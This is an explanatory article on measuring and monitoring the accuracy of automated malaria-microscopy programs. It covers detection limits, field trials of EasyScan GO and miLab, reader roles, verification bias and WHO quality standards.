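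A parasitemia of 0.1% is also an easy case. It equals about 5,000 parasites per microliter, since a microliter of blood holds about 5 million red cells. *Metrics to guide development of machine learning algorithms for malaria diagnosis* infers from WHO's tests for microscopists that a program should detect about 100 per microliter, or one infected cell in 50,000. At that level, nine out of ten samples of 5,000 cells contain no parasite. The paper recommends examining at least 250,000 red cells, which would contain about 5 infected ones. At a false alarm rate of 0.02%, the program would also flag 50 uninfected cells.

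### The lowest parasitemia a program can detect

So far we have assumed that every patient has the same false alarm rate. In practice the rate varies because slides differ in stain, dirt and thickness. *Metrics to guide development* uses this variation to estimate the limit of detection. Suppose false detections per microliter have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ across uninfected patients, and the average sensitivity per cell is s.

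1. A cutoff of μ + 1.65σ keeps 95% of uninfected patients below it, if the rates follow a bell curve.
2. The hardest infected patient to detect is one with a very clean slide, who has only about μ − 1.65σ false detections.
3. Detected parasites have to make up the difference between the two, which is 3.3σ.

With L parasites per microliter, the program detects s · L of them, so the limit of detection is

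L = 3.3σ / s

The limit does not depend on the mean because the cutoff already allows for it. A false alarm rate of 0.02% per cell means 1,000 false detections per microliter. If this number has a standard deviation of 200 across patients and s is 95%, the limit is about 700 parasites per microliter, seven times the target of 100. Reaching the target would require a standard deviation of at most 29, or 29 cells in 5 million. The paper describes the estimate as slightly optimistic. It also notes that a few very dirty slides often skew the distribution, in which case the developer should use the median and measure the spread separately above and below it.

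The developer can use this formula to choose both the cell threshold and the patient cutoff. For each candidate cell threshold, the developer sets the patient cutoff that gives the required specificity on uninfected patients and calculates L, then picks the pair with the lowest L. Clinics can have very different false alarm rates, so each may need its own pair. Uninfected slides are easy to collect and need no labels for individual cells, so this tuning takes fairly little work.

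Examining more blood also helps, within limits. Delahunt, Mehanian and Horning (2024), in *Driving down Poisson error can offset classification error in clinical tasks*, start with a microscopist who never makes a mistake. Under WHO's protocol, the microscopist examines about 0.0625 microliters of blood, the volume that holds 500 white blood cells. If patients have 50 parasites per microliter, that volume contains about 3 parasites on average, but in about 4% of patients it contains none, so even a perfect reader misses those infections.

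A program can compensate for weaker recognition by scanning more blood. With a sensitivity of 85% per parasite and a σ of 10 per microliter, it could detect 70 parasites per microliter by examining 0.2 microliters, about three times the microscopist's volume. Delahunt and colleagues call a detection limit of 50 parasites per microliter infeasible for this program. By their equations, it would need to examine a little over 1 microliter, so the obstacle is scanning time. Scanning more blood reduces only the error that comes from chance. If one clinic's slides are dirtier than another's, scanning more of each slide does not reduce that difference.

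### EasyScan GO in eleven countries

*Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO* (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022) shows how much slides matter. The trial tested an automated microscope at 11 sites in 11 countries in Africa, Asia and South America. At each site, two expert microscopists read the same slides as the device, 2,250 in all across the trial. None of the sites had supplied training images.

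The developers had set the patient cutoff in advance to give 90% specificity on slides from the sites that had supplied training images. In the field, specificity was 75.6%. It was 85.1% at the sites with better slides and 51.5% at the others, where the program classified nearly half of the uninfected patients as infected. The poorer slides had far more specks that resembled parasites, which pushed the count of false detections past the cutoff. Human experts could still read these slides accurately.

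Sensitivity was higher at the sites with poor slides (94.2% against 89.1%). Das and colleagues point out that the extra detections can push an infected patient over the cutoff for the wrong reason. The program worked worst at these sites, but a clinic that monitored only sensitivity would have thought the opposite.

The average sensitivity of 91.1% also depends on which patients were in the trial. The program detected 57% of infections with fewer than 200 parasites per microliter, 90% of those with 200 to 2,000, and about 95% or more of heavier ones. Only a tenth of the infected slides were in the lightest group. If half had been, overall sensitivity would have been about 76%. The program detected 96.5% of *P. vivax* infections but only 87.9% of those with *P. falciparum*, the more dangerous species, whose late forms rarely circulate, so the parasites visible in a blood sample are mostly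 small rings.

The same system had done well in an earlier test on reference slides. *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation slide set* reports that it correctly judged 33 of 35 slides, 20 of them uninfected. That test was unlikely to reveal the later problem, because even a perfect score on 20 uninfected slides is compatible with a false alarm rate of 16%, and carefully prepared slides don't have the dirt found at the weaker sites.

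### miLab in Ethiopia, Ghana and Spain

A newer device, miLab, avoids part of this problem by smearing and staining the blood itself. It then examines about 200,000 red cells, or 0.04 microliters of blood. *A digital microscope for the diagnosis of Plasmodium falciparum and Plasmodium vivax* (Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on patients with fever in Ethiopia and Ghana. *Correction* (Ewnetu, Badu and colleagues, 2026) republished that study's results table in November 2026 because the original contained errors. *Evaluating the diagnostic performance of miLab™ for detection of malaria parasites* (Addae, Awortwe-Quaicoe and colleagues, 2026) reported another trial in Ghana. *Automated microscopy for malaria diagnosis in a reference laboratory in nonendemic settings* (Martín-Ramírez, Lanza-Suárez and colleagues, 2026) tested samples from travelers and migrants in Spain. All three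 studies compared the device with PCR.

| Trial | Patients or samples | Infections counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewnetu and colleagues, Ethiopia | 659 | *P. falciparum*, over 200 per microliter | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| Ewnetu and colleagues, Ghana | 991 | *P. falciparum*, over 200 per microliter | 91.4% | 96.3% |
| Addae and colleagues, Ghana | 300 | All | 94.2% | 99.0% |
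| Martín-Ramírez and colleagues, Spain | 400 | All | 62.8% | 95.4% |

Much of the variation in sensitivity comes from which infections researchers count. In Ethiopia, PCR found malaria parasites in 495 patients, but more than half of them had 20 or fewer parasites per microliter. The device detected 213 of the 224 heavier infections (95%), but only 262 of all 495 (53%). A clinic treating fever may care mainly about the figure for heavier infections, because a very light infection is not always the cause of the fever, while a blood bank needs the figure for all infections.

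In Ethiopia, the device gave false positives for *P. falciparum* in 23 uninfected patients, after flagging one to five cells in each. Requiring at least six flagged cells would have removed all 23 false positives, but it would also have missed most patients with 100 parasites per microliter, who have only about four infected cells among 200,000. The device's operators also knew the microscopy and rapid test results, which may have influenced how they confirmed what it displayed.

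In the trial by Addae and colleagues, the device missed six infections. Four had fewer than 200 parasites per microliter, so chance could explain those misses. Another had 12,760, according to expert microscopy. The device's sample from that patient should have contained about 500 infected cells, so chance can't explain the miss. The researchers suspect a faulty smear, unusual parasites or a classification error. The device can therefore miss even heavy infections, which put patients most at risk, despite the usual assumption that sensitivity improves as parasitemia rises.

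The two routine microscopists in that trial found 87.5% and 59.6% of the infections. A program with 94% sensitivity looks better compared with the second microscopist than with an ideal standard, so a clinic should compare it with the people who read the clinic's slides.

The Spanish trial calculated sensitivity from valid results only. The device gave an error or an incomplete result for 50 of the 400 samples, 44 of which came from infected patients. Counting those 44 as missed lowers sensitivity from 62.8% to 54%. The device flagged another 63 samples for review, and an expert judged 26 of them infected. Conventional microscopy of thin smears, the laboratory's usual method, had a sensitivity of 62.1%, about the same as the device's 62.8%, but the device still needed an expert for one sample in six.

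### Triage, second reader or sole reader

The harm from an error depends on how the clinic uses the program's answer. When the program is the sole reader, its answer is the diagnosis. In triage, a microscopist checks only the patients whom the program flags. When the program is a second reader, a microscopist also reads every slide, and the clinic treats a patient as infected if either the program or the microscopist finds parasites.

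The table compares these roles for 10,000 patients, of whom 200 are infected. The program again has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The microscopist has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 92%, the averages that *Malaria microscopy evaluation and quality assurance in rural clinics* reports for rural clinics in western Kenya.

| Arrangement | Infected patients missed | False alarms | Slides read by the microscopist |
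|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopist alone | 48 | 784 | 10,000 |
| Program as sole reader | 20 | 490 | 0 |
| Program as triage | 63 | 39 | 670 |
| Program as second reader | 5 | 1,235 | 10,000 |

Triage nearly eliminates false alarms, but it misses more infected patients than either reader alone, because both the program and the microscopist have to flag a patient. With a microscopist who made no mistakes, triage would still miss 20 infected patients. If the program serves as a second reader instead, the two together miss an infected patient only when both do, but a false alarm from either one counts.

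These figures assume the two readers make independent errors. In practice both find light infections difficult, so the second reader would probably miss more than 5 and triage somewhat fewer than 63.

The roles also call for different thresholds. A triage program should have very high sensitivity, since nobody looks again at the patients it rules out, and the microscopist can deal with extra false alarms. The mammography program TRUST, described in the section on thresholds, also has this role. A program that serves as the sole reader needs high specificity as well. Das and colleagues suggest using EasyScan GO to check microscopists' work, where a disagreement leads to another reading instead of treatment.

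### The missed cases nobody tests

A clinic that gives a confirming test only to flagged patients can't measure sensitivity. In the running example at a prevalence of 2%, the program flags 670 patients, and the confirming test finds malaria in 180 of them. The other 20 infected patients are among the 9,330 who weren't tested further, so the clinic has no record of their infections and the program's sensitivity appears to be 100%.

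The clinic's records would still show no misses if a new batch of stain cut the program's sensitivity to 50%, even though the clinic would confirm only 100 cases instead of 180. The positive predictive value would drop from 27% to 17%, but the clinic could easily attribute the drop to a season with fewer malaria cases. Statisticians call this error verification bias, because the program's result determines which patients get the confirmatory test.

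The remedy is to test some of the negatives. The Kenyan figures above could be calculated only because experts reread slides that the clinics had called negative as well as positive ones. The clinics had missed 132 of 552 infections. *Quality of inpatient test-and-treat malaria case-management in public and private hospitals* reports a recheck of 211 slides from hospitals in Nigeria. Experts found parasites on only 41 of the 137 slides that the hospitals had called positive, and on 3 of the 74 that they had called negative. Rechecking only the positives would have put the hospitals' sensitivity at 100% instead of 93%. Three misses are too few for a precise estimate, and the share of infected patients among the negatives could be anywhere from 1% to 11%.

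### Monitoring a program in use

The checks below cover both kinds of error. They apply to any of the three roles.

1. Store the score, the number of flagged cells, the number of cells examined and the clinic for every patient, including those for whom the program gave no valid result.
2. Each month, draw a random sample of the patients whom the program called negative and give them the same reference test as the positives. PCR is better than a second look at the same slide, because a bad smear can mislead both readers. The people doing the test should not know the program's answer.
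3. Multiply the share of infected patients in the sample by the total number of negatives. This estimates the number missed, and sensitivity is then the number found divided by the number found plus the number missed.
4. Track the false alarm rate of each clinic on patients whom the reference test has cleared. An increase often means that the stain, the camera or the slide preparation has changed.
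5. Calculate sensitivity separately by parasite density and species, and by clinic and age group where the numbers allow.
6. Decide in advance which results will lead to a new cutoff, a return to manual reading or a search for the cause.

The sample of negatives has to be large when the disease is rare. With 20 infected patients among 9,330 negatives, a sample of 300 has an even chance of containing none. If it contains none, the classifier could still have missed 93 patients, which would mean a sensitivity of only 66%. If the clinic sees 10,000 patients and tests 300 negatives each month, it will test 3,600 negatives in a year and find about eight infections. Sensitivity would then lie between about 81% and 95%.

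A clinic can make better use of its tests by testing a larger share of patients just below the cutoff, where missed infections are probably more common. It then has to weight the results. If it tests one in ten patients in a group, each infected patient it finds there counts as ten. It should still test some patients with counts far below the cutoff, since miLab missed a patient with 12,760 parasites per microliter.

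A laboratory can detect problems faster by running the same few slides with known parasite densities through the program every week, including some with about 100 parasites per microliter. This reveals a broken camera or a bad software update within days, but it doesn't measure sensitivity among the clinic's own patients.

### What WHO's standards require

WHO's requirements for malaria microscopy are a reasonable model for monitoring a program, although WHO wrote them for human readers. Its *Malaria microscopy quality assurance manual* (2015) guides national malaria programs and reference laboratories. On its current Global Malaria Programme pages, WHO asks for regular retraining and grading of microscopists with a validated set of reference slides, and for a lasting system of slide validation that detects gross failures and leads to their correction.

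The grades are based on error rates. According to *Towards harmonization of microscopy methods for malaria clinical research studies*, a microscopist at level 1, the highest, detects at least 90% of infections with a false positive rate of at most 2.5%. A microscopist at level 4 detects fewer than 70% or has a false positive rate above 10%. EasyScan GO had a false positive rate of 24% in the field, which puts it at level 4 on that measure.

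The grades don't account for prevalence. For a reader who just meets the level 1 standard, the positive predictive value is 90% when 20% of patients are infected, but 42% when 2% are infected.

WHO's grades for clinical microscopists also depend on the mix of patients. *Metrics to guide development* explains that the grades assume WHO's own test set, in which the 20 slides used to test detection of infection have only 80 to 200 parasites per microliter. A developer who reaches 90% on heavier infections therefore can't claim the same grade as a microscopist who reaches 90% on those slides.

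The paper therefore recommends that developers report sensitivity by parasite density and species, and specificity at the same cutoff. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals, which make results from small subgroups easier to judge. EasyScan GO's field trial had only 102 infections below 200 parasites per microliter, so the interval for its 57% sensitivity in that range runs from 47% to 67%.
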